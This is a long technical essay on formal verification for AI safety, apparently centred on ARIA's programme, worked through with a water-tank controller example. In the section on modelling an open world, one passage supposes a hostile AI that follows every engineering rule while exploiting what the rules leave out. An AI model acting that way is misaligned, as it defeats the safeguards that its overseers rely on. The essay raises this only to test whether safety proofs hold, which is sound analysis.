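These diagrams are based on category theory, which studies how things compose while assuming as little as possible about what they are made of. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) uses it to separate a system from its interface, the part through which it interacts with its surroundings. A wiring pattern connects interfaces and does not depend on the systems behind them. For example, the pattern "two tanks joined by a pipe" stays the same if a detailed simulation replaces one tank's one-line model.

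Libkind and Myers's framework also includes maps between systems, which can represent simplifications, simulations, possible histories, steady states and certain functions used to prove safety. Some earlier categorical approaches handled wiring well but allowed maps only between systems with identical interfaces. Another allowed different interfaces but required each one to have an input side and an output side, which does not suit a pipe that can carry flow in either direction. Libkind and Myers give general constructions that produce systems, wiring patterns and maps of the right form from starting points including differential equations, Petri nets, partially observed decision processes and systems that share variables.

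Existing languages each have their own way to combine models, but a theorem about one seldom helps with another. The categorical approach offers a common framework, in which mathematicians can prove a result about wiring once and apply it to every kind of system that fits. Myers and Matteo Capucci, who leads another theory project, have since taken a similar approach to Lyapunov functions, which certify stability.

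Uncertainty has been harder to fit in. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, describes nondeterminism as an open question for the approach, because existing examples had problems with the notion of a system's trajectory, and constructs theories of nondeterministic systems that do fit. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) continued the work on combining nondeterminism with chance. The framework that ARIA hopes will hold every kind of model was therefore still being extended to handle nondeterminism and chance, both of which ARIA's credal sets require.

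Libkind and Myers also concede that the behaviour of the parts does not always determine the behaviour of the whole. One can often derive some of it from the parts and then study the remainder, but in the two-tank example the remainder is the part that matters. A common notation also doesn't make hard calculations easy, and the worked examples so far include urns, a robot that moves twice and a probabilistic riddle. Engineers would have to learn the notation before they could benefit from it. ARIA anticipated this in 2024, when it offered to fund people who make videos and tutorials explaining the "more arcane mathematical concepts".

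Other funded projects take different approaches, and ARIA's descriptions of them cover what they intend to do, not results. Radu Calinescu's group in York aims to combine probability, nondeterminism and partial observation in one framework that also learns from data. Pawel Sobocinski's group in Tallinn wants to add first-order logic to string diagrams, which would let people draw specifications as well as models.

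### Replacing one model with another

Verification often uses a simpler model than the one engineers trust most. The result applies to the trusted model only if somebody proves how the two are related. Without such a proof, Bak and Tran's result about a rounded version of ACAS Xu establishes nothing about the original networks.

ARIA wants the language to express three such relations. Exact simulation means that every move in the detailed model has a matching move in the simpler one. Its two-way form, bisimulation, also requires the reverse. A tank model that tracks water level and temperature is bisimilar to one that tracks only the level, as long as temperature never affects the level. Any guarantee about the level then holds for both.

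A sound abstraction allows every behaviour of the detailed model and possibly more. Suppose the engineer groups levels into bands one decimetre wide and, for simplicity, limits disturbances to three centimetres. With the controller that halves deviations, a tank in the band from 3 to 4 decimetres will next be somewhere between 1.2 and 2.3, so the banded model permits a move to either the 1 to 2 band or the 2 to 3 band. But a tank at 3.1 can only reach the lower band, so the banded model includes a move that the detailed model rules out. If the banded model is safe despite these extra moves, the detailed model is safe too. If it is unsafe, the coarse bands may be the only reason, and the engineer has to try narrower ones.

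Bounded approximation allows the models to differ by up to a known amount. If, from every state, their probabilities for each possible event in the next hour differ by at most d, then their probabilities of harm within 24 hours differ by at most 24d. If the simple model gives a risk of 0.5% and d = 0.0005, the detailed model's risk is at most 0.5% + 1.2% = 1.7%, which is within the owner's 2% limit.

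The choice of distance matters, though. ARIA suggests one based on the Kantorovich distance, which measures how far, on average, one must shift probability to turn one distribution into another. This distance is only eight millimetres between disturbances with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but the probability of a disturbance above three centimetres differs by a factor of fifty. A small Kantorovich distance is therefore not enough to limit the risk of a rare event unless the proof also leaves a margin around the danger threshold.

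Fernando Rosas leads a theory project that aims to find which variables a world model needs and how finely to describe them. The project also aims to characterise "leaky" abstractions, in which omitted details still affect the result. Critics of formal verification worry most about these leaks.

### Can anyone trust a model of an open world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

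The dangers people most fear from AI are harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks that proving a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data, and a map of a millionth of a human brain made by Google researchers took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same complaint about biology, comparing a request for such a proof to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

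One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking a stronger proposal than the one being made. Proving that a synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens does not require simulating a body. Dickson also takes advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, whereas ARIA asks for a bound on the probability of harm that holds across a class of models. He would answer that such a bound is an estimate and is only as good as that class of models.

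How much a conservative class helps depends on what the modellers got wrong. With the controller that halves deviations, the tank has about a 1% risk of leaving its permitted range in a day even if the standard deviation is 2.5 decimetres, though the risk rises to about 8% at 3 decimetres. The engineer could therefore have underestimated the disturbances by a factor of 25 without invalidating the owner's 2% limit. But if the engineer forgot that pipes can burst, no range of standard deviations will help. A leak of six decimetres an hour would take the level from 1 to −5.5 after one hour, −8.75 after two and about −10.4 after three, so the tank would fail in the third hour. Dickson's objection is strongest when a model has omissions like this one.

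The run-time monitoring that ARIA plans could catch some omissions in time for a backup controller to take over. After one hour of the leak, the level is six decimetres below the prediction. That is 30 standard deviations even with a standard deviation of 0.2 decimetres, and the operator has two hours left to act. If the engineer had cautiously allowed standard deviations up to 2.5 decimetres, the same reading could be only 2.4 standard deviations off. A healthy tank with disturbances that large would produce such a reading about once in sixty hours. More conservative classes therefore make run-time checks less sensitive, because more readings are consistent with the model. A late warning also doesn't help if the harm is irreversible, like the release of a pathogen.

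The remaining reply is to stay within domains that engineers understand. Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark proposed building provably safe systems, defended the idea in the comments on Dickson's essay. He points out that there are about five million bridges and that collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers know the conditions under which their equations hold, and a proof assistant could check that a design follows their rules. For DNA, he proposes a target that is much easier to model, a synthesiser that makes a sequence only if an authority has signed it and whose hardware erases its keys if someone tampers with it. He also argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a fair answer to worst-case results such as Young's. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*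 reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

Another commenter objected that design rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules omit, and a hostile AI would act like that designer. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He proposes proving safety against every action available to a specified class of adversaries, but someone has to specify that class. The difficulty is similar to that of modelling a ship's power supply, which never fails on a circuit diagram but is far too complicated to analyse at the level of basic physics.

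Omohundro also noted that known physics appears to cover everything in ordinary experience. Even if it does, as one of his critics pointed out, engineers mostly connect physics to larger-scale models through measurements and local approximations rather than a chain of proven abstractions. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, one of the high levels requires such a chain.

A proof can sometimes do without a theory of how people behave. The neighbour's tap draws at most four decimetres an hour. If it stays fully open, the controller that halves deviations keeps the level about eight decimetres below target, inside the permitted metre. The guarantee holds whatever the neighbour does, because the model assumes only a limit on the tap's flow. This approach works when physical limits keep every possible choice harmless. It fails for Dickson's example of a chatbot that must never misinform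 anyone, because the harm depends on what people come to believe and whom they tell. Allowing for every possible reaction would rule out almost any answer.

ARIA plans to model systems of both kinds. Its 2026 list includes water and wastewater operations, for which the replies to Dickson are strong. But in 2024 it described its most ambitious goal as a single composite model of all the processes critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. Such a model would have to include biology, politics and hostile AI systems, and no conservative class, monitor or restriction of scope yet offers a way to know what the model has left out.

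## Specifications: stating what counts as acceptable

A world model describes what can happen to the tank, and the specification states which of those outcomes are acceptable. Its author has to choose what it refers to, such as a network's outputs, the water level or the state of a neighbour's cellar, and what form the claim takes.

### Forms of specification

The simplest form concerns a neural network on its own. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions: whenever the input meets one, the output must meet the other. The standard example is local robustness, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write like this:

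for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

A network is robust around a chosen input x̂ if any input that differs from x̂ by at most ε produces an output that differs from the output at x̂ by at most δ. For the tank, setting x̂ = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 means that when the water is 40 centimetres too high, a sensor error of up to one centimetre changes the hourly correction by at most two centimetres. Researchers took up robustness after finding that image classifiers could change their answers when pixels were altered too slightly for a person to notice.

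A reach-avoid property concerns the whole system over time. It names a goal to reach and a danger to avoid on the way. Writing x_t for the deviation after t hours, one for the tank is

for some t ≤ 6: |x_t| ≤ 0.5, and |x_s| < 10 for all s ≤ t

This means that the water level comes within five centimetres of its target in at most six hours, and until then it is always less than a metre from it.

Probabilistic temporal logic adds operators for time and probability to ordinary logic. It can express the owner's 2% limit, but also claims about what should happen after a problem starts:

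P≥0.98 [ always≤24 ( |x| ≥ 5 → P≥0.9 [ eventually≤3 |x| ≤ 1 ] ) ]

In words, with probability at least 98%, the following holds at every hour of the day: if the level is at least half a metre off target, it has at least a 90% chance of being within ten centimetres of the target at some point in the next three hours.

ARIA's 2024 call for theory proposals treated such a logic as optional. Its basic requirement was a language for linear inequalities between the probabilities of conditions at different times, joined by "and" and "or". The owner's limit doesn't quite fit that form, because it concerns the whole day and not any one hour, but a stricter condition does:

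P(|x₁| ≥ 10) + P(|x₂| ≥ 10) + … + P(|x₂₄| ≥ 10) ≤ 0.02

The chance that at least one of 24 events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so this condition implies the owner's. By 2026, ARIA's thesis described specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries.

Its example of a counterfactual query is a limit on harm relative to doing nothing. With P_u for probabilities when the controller runs and P_0 for probabilities when the pump stays idle, one version is

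P_u(harm) ≤ P_0(harm) + ε

so the controller may add at most ε to the risk that exists without it. The attraction is clear in the burst-pipe case, where the controller that halves deviations fails in the third hour. It breaks the 2% limit, but an idle pump would have failed in the second. The relative limit doesn't blame the controller for the pipe.

A relative limit can also be too permissive. If storms raise the standard deviation of the hourly disturbance to 2.5 decimetres, an idle pump has roughly a 70% chance of failing within a day, while the halving controller has about a 1% chance. A poor controller with a 60% risk would satisfy the relative limit even with ε = 0. Comparing totals also lets a controller cause floods on some days as long as it prevents as many on others. A stricter version limits the probability of harm on days when the idle pump would have been safe under the same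 disturbances. This requires a world model that describes what would have happened on the same day without the controller.

### From pedestrians to pixels

The requirement "do not hit a pedestrian" is about positions, but a camera-based network receives only a grid of numbers. To translate the requirement into a condition on that grid, a compiler would need a rule for identifying which grids show a pedestrian and where. Engineers trained the network because nobody could write that rule down.

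Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call the underlying problem the embedding gap. In their account, an encoder turns meaningful quantities into the plain numbers that a network takes in, and a decoder turns its outputs back. A proof about the whole system then needs three results:

- The network has some property stated in plain numbers.
- Any network with that property, placed between the encoder and the decoder, has a corresponding property in real-world units.
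- Any component with the real-world property keeps the whole system safe.

Specialised verifiers can often prove the network property, and proof assistants suit reasoning about the whole system, but neither suits the middle result, which depends on how the encoder turns the physical scene into numbers. The encoder may be a single line of arithmetic if a sensor reports a distance, but with a camera the conversion is affected by the weather, the lens and any dirt on it, and there is no formula to compile.

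Even a simple encoder can cause problems. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "Yes" or "No", encoded as 0 and 1. Verifiers need much less computation to handle a continuous range than a list of alternatives, so people usually let the input lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The verifier may then reject a network because of how it behaves at 0.97, a value that doesn't correspond to either answer.

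Ideally, the specification would cover the inputs that the network will receive in use, but usually nobody has a precise definition of that set. For images, the usual substitute is to require robustness in a small region around each picture in a dataset. This leaves out many of the inputs that matter. For example, moving a pedestrian ten pixels to the left changes many pixels by large amounts, so the new picture usually falls outside the region. And if the network misses the pedestrian in the original picture, local robustness as defined above only guarantees nearly the same wrong output for nearby pictures. Some versions require the correct label, but they still cover only the regions around pictures that somebody has already labelled.

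### Vehicle

Vehicle is a language and compiler for cases where someone can write the encoder down. Its main example is a car on a straight road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line is off by at most 0.25. A small neural network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c(x, y) in sideways velocity. The network has to satisfy

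for all x, y: |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 ⟹ |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The road's width doesn't appear in the formula but can be derived from it. The expression c(x, y) + 2x − y is where the car would be at the next step if the sensor were perfect and the wind didn't shift, and the formula keeps this position within 1.25 metres of the centre line. Sensor errors can add up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind up to 1 metre. Since 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, the car stays within three metres of the centre line, which is the distance to the edge of the road.

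The user writes this condition in metres and adds the encoder, (x + 4)/8, which maps readings between −4 and 4 to numbers between 0 and 1. From that one text the compiler produces a loss function for training and questions for Marabou, a neural network verifier. It also produces a statement for the proof assistant Agda, where Daggitt and colleagues prove the result about the whole car. In the questions for Marabou, the metres have gone. With x₀ and x₁ for the encoded readings and y₀ for the output, one question amounts to whether any x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 give

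y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

An expert on cars could check the original, but would struggle to see a road in this.

Similarly, suppose a verifier proves that the tank's network satisfies |x + u(x)| < 9 for all x with |x| < 10. The level can then leave its permitted range only if a single disturbance exceeds one decimetre. Even with a standard deviation of 0.2, the upper end of the credal set, the probability of this within 24 hours is about 14 in a million, far below the owner's 2%. The network that always outputs −30 passed the earlier test on the sign of its output but would fail this one.

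Vehicle can't verify more than Marabou can. It rejects conditions that multiply unknowns together or alternate between "for all" and "there exists", and its error messages identify which part caused the problem. Some security questions involve this alternation, such as whether there exists a sticker that fools a network for all pictures. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that for broad classes of such questions, each extra alternation raises the upper bound on difficulty by one level of a standard hierarchy, whose higher levels computer scientists believe to be harder.

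The Agda proof also relies on Vehicle's report that Marabou verified the network. Daggitt and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that the compiler's translations for training and verification are sound, but they don't have one for the translation into Agda. They describe the car as a toy scenario, and a real car would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

Vehicle is partly a response to VNN-LIB, the format most verifiers share. The robustness condition for a small image, which can be stated in one line, takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, VNN-LIB has no formally defined meaning, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets it correctly. It also can't refer to two networks at once. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes how CAISAR, a French platform, gets around that limit by moving part of the specification into the network.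 If a condition feeds one network's output into another, CAISAR combines the two into a single larger network that ordinary verifiers can handle.

### Truth as a number

Networks trained only on data often violate the properties people want, so Vehicle also uses the specification in training. Training reduces a number called the loss in small steps that follow its slope, or gradient. A formula that is either true or false has no slope to follow, so a differentiable logic replaces true and false with a score for how badly the formula fails.

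Komendantskaya and Atkey lead an ARIA theory project on such logics. Its main results so far are in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026). The logic in these papers gives truer claims lower scores, and a simple comparison is true when its score is at most 0. For example, the claim "the next level is at most 9" has the score a = x + u(x) − 9.

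The difficulty is "and". The obvious score for "A and B" is the larger of the two scores, a and b, but then training receives no signal about the other claim. Flinkow and colleagues use a smooth version:

A and B: (1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

As p grows, this approaches the larger score. For any finite p, both claims affect the gradient, but some logical meaning is lost. The formula "A and A" should mean the same as A, but its score is a + (ln 2)/p. Suppose the next level is 8.9, so that A is true with a = −0.1. At p = 5, a setting used in the experiments, "A and A" scores −0.1 + 0.139 = +0.039, which would count as false under the same rule. The corresponding "or" can make a false claim count as true. If the next level is 9.1, A is false, but "A or A" scores −0.039.

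An earlier theorem shows that no operation on real numbers can always pass a training signal to both claims, give the same result however one groups the claims, and make "A and A" equal to A. The new logic violates the last property by a known amount. Proofs remain valid as long as the verifier uses the original formula, because a bad loss function can then only waste training. The violation would be dangerous if someone treated a low loss as evidence of safety.

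An older logic, DL2, guarantees that the loss is zero exactly when the property holds. But Capucci and colleagues point out that the loss is never exactly zero in practice. They prove that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the formula is provable in their calculus, so every value of the loss has a logical meaning.

But the result covers one input at a time. A guarantee must hold for all inputs, but the logic doesn't express "for all x". Training approximates it by searching for the worst input. ARIA calls the project "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML". Predicate logic includes "for all" and "there exists", so the name describes a goal that these two papers haven't reached. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this is hard because such logics often lose either completeness or continuity when extended to quantifiers.

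Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues show that the choice of logic can matter a great deal. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and to keep the right answer under small changes to the pixels. With a logic that scores "and" by taking an extreme value, an automated attack failed to find a counterexample for 94.7% of the images, but the verifier Marabou couldn't verify any of the sample it checked. A likely reason is that the attack, like training, follows the gradient of the loss. In that logic the gradient vanishes once the property holds, so it can't guide the search to nearby failures. With the new logic, only 67.7% of images withstood the attack, but Marabou verified 46%. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.1%.

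The 46% is an average of five training runs with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and a rival logic did equally well on a simpler robustness property. Capucci and Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers, so the result isn't an independent test of the theory. Flinkow and colleagues also concede that they have no proven bound connecting a network's loss to whether it satisfies the exact specification.

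### Specifications that go wrong

A specification can be formal and still useless, as the owner's 2% limit is. With the pump switched off, disturbances move the water level, but after a day their combined standard deviation is only about half a decimetre, or one decimetre if the hourly figure is 0.2. The water starts nine decimetres from the limit, so the risk over that day is practically zero and a verifier would correctly approve an idle pump. Over a year, the same pump would have about a 57% chance of failing, even with the smaller disturbances.

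A machine can detect a specification that an idle controller satisfies by running the verifier on a controller that does nothing and warning the author if it passes. The reach-avoid property fixes the problem. With the pump idle, a level that starts ten centimetres too high has only about a 2% chance of coming within five centimetres of the target in six hours, so a requirement to succeed 98% of the time rules out the idle controller. Local robustness can also be satisfied trivially, since a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust. But this check can't determine whether idleness is a fault, because in some cases, such as a DNA synthesiser that refuses every order during an emergency, it might be acceptable.

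A related mistake is to write a condition that never applies. Suppose an engineer writes "whenever x is between 50 and 100, u(x) is negative", thinking in centimetres when the model uses decimetres. If the model never allows levels that high, every network satisfies the specification. A solver can catch the mistake by checking whether any permitted state meets the condition.

Contradictory requirements are frustrating but safe, because no controller can satisfy them and so no certificate can exist. But if the assumptions contradict each other, every controller passes. For example, an engineer might assume in one file that the inflow is at least two decimetres an hour and in another that it is at most one. The class M of world models is then empty, and "for all m in M, P_m(harm) ≤ ε" is true because there is no m to check.

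Solvers are good at finding direct contradictions such as this one. It is harder to detect requirements that conflict only because of how the world works. Suppose the pump can change the level by at most three decimetres an hour, and the level must stay within a metre of its target even if a pipe bursts. These statements are logically consistent, but if a leak drains six decimetres an hour, the level falls by three an hour even with the pump at full capacity, and the tank fails within four hours whatever the controller does. To detect this conflict, a machine has to prove that no possible controller would work. It can do this for small models, but no algorithm can settle every case for general systems that mix continuous change with switching.

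Omitted harms are the hardest to find because the formulas themselves contain no errors. The car's specification in Vehicle would accept a controller that, in steady wind, swings the car between 1.2 metres left and 1.2 metres right of the centre line at every step, because the car stays on the road and the formula doesn't cover the passengers. A controller for the tank might pump the surplus into the neighbour's cellar to keep the level perfect.

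If the world model includes the cellar, software can flag that the specification omits it, or show the owner a simulated day in which the cellar floods. A limit on how much anything may change relative to doing nothing could even catch the flood without naming it. If the world model omits the cellar too, none of these methods helps, and somebody who knows the street has to point it out.

### What people specify in practice

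Work from 2025 and 2026 still concentrates on the properties that are easiest to write. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes robustness against deliberately altered inputs as the most studied property of neural networks. Two of the four properties that Flinkow and colleagues tested were forms of robustness. The other two used some knowledge of the world. One required that a classifier not confuse clothing with footwear, and the other that it not report two opposite faces of a die as both visible. Even these had to hold only in small regions around existing pictures. On the dice, Marabou verified just 14.7% of cases after training with the new logic and 6.2% after ordinary training.

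Language models are much further from this kind of treatment. ARIA's 2024 call included them among the systems its languages should be able to represent, but representing a model does not specify what it ought to write. Daggitt and colleagues consider Vehicle hard to apply to language because the field lacks clear criteria for correctness. Robustness doesn't supply them, because a language model turns words into lists of numbers, and almost every point near a sentence's numbers corresponds to no sentence at all, like 0.97 in the "Yes" or "No" example. A larger region might contain the same sentence with "not" added, where the answer ought to change.

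Nobody appears to have a usable formal specification for the general behaviour of a language model. People can specify some of its outputs, such as a program that must sort a list correctly, because programs already have an exact meaning. To specify medical advice, they would first have to define what makes an answer misleading.

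## Certificates: proving that a controller meets its specification

The tank has a world model and a specification, but nobody has yet shown that its network meets the owner's 2% limit. A proof has to establish what corrections the network can output, and then how those corrections affect the water level over 24 hours. The first step concerns a single calculation, but the second needs different tools because it involves chance and time.

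### What the network can output

Bound propagation computes guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs from ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. Suppose for a moment that the tank's network has only two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and that its output is

u(x) = −½ · max(0, x) + ½ · max(0, −x)

This equals −x/2 for every x, but a verifier has to derive that. The engineer wants to know how far u(x) can be from −x/2 for x between −10 and 10.

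The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 10, so u(x) lies between −5 and 5. Since −x/2 covers the same range, these bounds allow the two to differ by as much as 10. The true difference is zero, but the method does not track that both neurons depend on the same x.

Bounding each term with straight lines preserves some of that information. Over this range, max(0, x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 5, and max(0, −x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + 5. Substituting these bounds into the formula shows that u(x) stays within 2.5 of −x/2. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through a network and then adjusts them to make the final range as narrow as possible.

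Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. If x is positive, the first outputs x and the second outputs 0. The bounds are exact in each case, so one split proves that the difference is zero. The tree of splits can serve as a certificate. A checker confirms that the cases at the ends of the branches cover the whole input range, then recomputes the bound for each case.

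Trees can become enormous because every neuron that might be on either side of its bend may need a split, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which could produce up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Good bounds make most splits unnecessary, and when a network has only a few inputs, tools can split the input ranges instead.

General-purpose solvers offer another route. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To prove a claim, an engineer asks the solver to find a state that violates it. Suppose a verifier has shown that the tank's real network stays within 0.1 of −0.5x wherever |x| is at most 10, and let y = x + u(x) be the level before the disturbance arrives. To prove that y never reaches 9, the solver looks for values that satisfy

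x ≤ 10, y ≤ 0.5x + 0.1 and y ≥ 9

The inequalities have no solution, because multiplying the first by 0.5 and adding the second gives y ≤ 5.1, which contradicts y ≥ 9. Finding the right multipliers may take a long search, but a checker only has to redo the sum.

Alethe and LFSC (the Logical Framework with Side Conditions) are file formats for such proofs. An Alethe proof is a list of steps, each of which lists the rule it applies, taken from a fixed catalogue, and the earlier steps it relies on. For the arithmetic above, the file would record the multipliers. In LFSC, the rules come in a separate file, which can include small programs for the checker to run. One checker can then handle many logics, but the rule file becomes part of the trusted base. In either format, a proof about a neural network may need a separate argument for every combination of bends that the solver could not rule out,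 so the file can grow as quickly as a branch-and-bound tree.

### Functions that replace simulation

Knowing what the network does in one hour is not enough to tell what will happen over 24, and nobody can follow every possible sequence of disturbances. Control engineers instead use a function that assigns a number to each state, and prove a condition on how that number changes in a single step. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this method as a proof rule paired with a function that satisfies it. Under the rule, the single-step condition implies the long-term claim, so only the function has to be found for each new system.

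A Lyapunov function proves stability. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Engineers have usually built these functions by hand, often from the energy of the physical system. For the tank without disturbances, V(x) = x² almost works. The network leaves a deviation of at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. This is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.2, so V falls until the water is within two centimetres of its target.

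A barrier function proves safety by separating the states a system can reach from the forbidden ones. Suppose no disturbance exceeds three centimetres. If the deviation |x| is at most 1 (ten centimetres), the next deviation is at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9, so a tank that starts within ten centimetres of its target always stays within that range. The barrier function is |x| − 1. It is zero or negative at the start and positive in every forbidden state, and no step can take it from zero or below to above zero. To check these conditions, a solver needs to examine only one step from each state.

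That proof has no time limit, but it assumes that the disturbance has a maximum, and a normally distributed disturbance has none. Even with a standard deviation of one centimetre, a disturbance above three centimetres occurs on about 6% of days. The owner's limit concerns probability, so proving that the controller meets it requires a probabilistic certificate.

### The tank's certificate

A supermartingale is a quantity that does not rise on average. The standard example is the money held by a gambler who starts with £1, plays games that are fair or worse, and can't go into debt. This gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at £100 and have more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such games.

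For the tank, V(x) = x² corresponds to the gambler's money. It starts at 1, and the owner's limit is V = 100. Unlike the gambler's money, V can rise a little on average when the water is close to its target, because disturbances push the water away. The certificate has to allow for that rise.

The network leaves a deviation of at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, and a disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation σ adds σ² to the average square. The average change in V over an hour is therefore at most

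(0.5|x| + 0.1)² + σ² − x² = −0.75x² + 0.1|x| + 0.01 + σ²

This expression is largest at |x| = 1/15, where it equals 0.0133 + σ². With σ = 0.1, V rises on average by at most c = 0.0233 an hour.

Now add an allowance of c for every hour that remains. The sum V + c × (hours left) does not rise on average, since the allowance shrinks by at least as much as V can grow. It starts at 1 + 24c, and it is at least 100 if the tank reaches the owner's limit. The gambler's argument then gives

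P(|x| ≥ 10 at some hour up to 24) ≤ (1 + 24c)/100 = 1.56%

This is below 2%, so the network meets its specification. The certificate consists of the function x², the number c, and the proof that u(x) stays within 0.1 of −0.5x. Apart from the bound on the network, a checker has to confirm only one quadratic inequality and one division.

If the standard deviation is 0.2, c rises to 0.0533, the bound becomes 2.28%, and the proof fails. The proof works for standard deviations up to about 0.168, so it does not cover the whole credal set, which runs from 0.1 to 0.2.

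The true risk of the tank failing within a day is below one in 10¹³⁰ in both cases. From any permitted level, the network brings the water to within 5.1 decimetres of the target before the disturbance arrives, so the tank can fail only if a single disturbance reaches 4.9 decimetres. That is more than 24 standard deviations even at the higher noise level.

The bound is loose partly because the proof uses only the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance, not the bell shape of the normal distribution. A different disturbance could be zero nearly always but move the water by 10.2 decimetres, up or down with equal chance, about once in 2,600 hours. Its standard deviation would also be 0.2, and it would make the tank fail on about 0.9% of days. The same certificate covers this case, so its bound can't be near one in 10¹³⁰. The proof also allows for the worst possible rise in V every hour,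 although at the starting level V actually falls by at least 0.6 on average.

A failed proof means that this particular function did not give a small enough bound. It does not provide a counterexample or show that the network is unsafe. With V(x) = x⁴ instead of x², the same calculation for the same network and the doubled noise gives a bound of about 0.014%, because it uses more of what the engineer knows about the normal distribution.

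A controller that fails the proof can still be safer than one that passes. If the pump stays idle, V = x² rises by σ² = 0.04 an hour at the higher noise level, which gives a bound of 1.96%. The idle pump therefore passes the test that the network fails, although its true risk is far greater. The network fails because its small errors near the target raise the bound, even though they do no harm, while its ability to return the water from further away does not lower it.

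The owner still shouldn't treat a failed proof as permission to run the tank. Without the x⁴ function or the argument about single disturbances, nobody would know whether the problem was in the proof or the controller.

### Learning the function

Choosing x⁴ took one guess, but a system with dozens of interacting variables may need a function that nobody would guess. Researchers increasingly train a neural network to be the function. They sample states of the system and train the network until it satisfies the one-step condition on all of them. A verifier then checks the condition on every state. If it finds a counterexample, the software adds that state to the training data and resumes training. The guarantee depends only on the verifier, however the network was trained.

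In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which ARIA partly funded, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained neural networks to prove that chip designs satisfy properties over unlimited time. One of their examples is a buffer that fills with seven packets, empties, and fills again. To prove that it will always become full again, they use a ranking function, which computer scientists have long used to prove that programs stop. The function assigns each state a number no higher than 14, and the number falls at every tick of the clock while the buffer is not full. The number can't keep falling forever, so the buffer must eventually fill.

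Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten standard designs. Each tool had five hours per task. The neural method solved 180, the better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57 respectively. With eight minutes per task, the neural method would have solved as many as nuXmv did with five hours. The networks had just two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 neurons.

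Results on some designs differ greatly from the averages. For a video controller, training got stuck and the neural method solved none of the ten tasks, while the commercial tool solved all of them. For a serial transmitter, the neural method took minutes, while the other tools finished within a second. Since the 194 tasks come from only ten designs, it is hard to tell how often engineers would meet each kind of design.

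Training succeeded on 93% of the tasks, generally within five minutes, and only four tasks needed another round of training after a counterexample. But on 97% of tasks the solver took longer to check the function than the computer had taken to learn it, which complicates the usual claim that checking takes less work than finding. Checking was still much easier than proving the property directly, and that comparison matters more for the method's usefulness. But a solver that works for hours is a large and complicated program. Anyone who doesn't want to trust it would also need it to produce a proof, in a format such as Alethe, that a smaller program can check.

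Before checking, the software rounds the trained network to whole-number arithmetic and uses the rounded version as the certificate. The proof therefore applies to exactly the numbers that were checked, which avoids the common weakness of a gap between real and computer arithmetic.

### Joining certificates

Learning one function for an entire waterworks may be too hard, so researchers have tried to build large certificates from small ones. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić et al., 2023), an early example, divides a long task into stages, each with a goal to reach and dangers to avoid. It trains a controller and a supermartingale certificate for each stage, then combines the stages' success probabilities. If two successive stages each succeed with probability at least 99%, both succeed with probability at least 98%. The paper tests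 this method in a simulated nine-room building.

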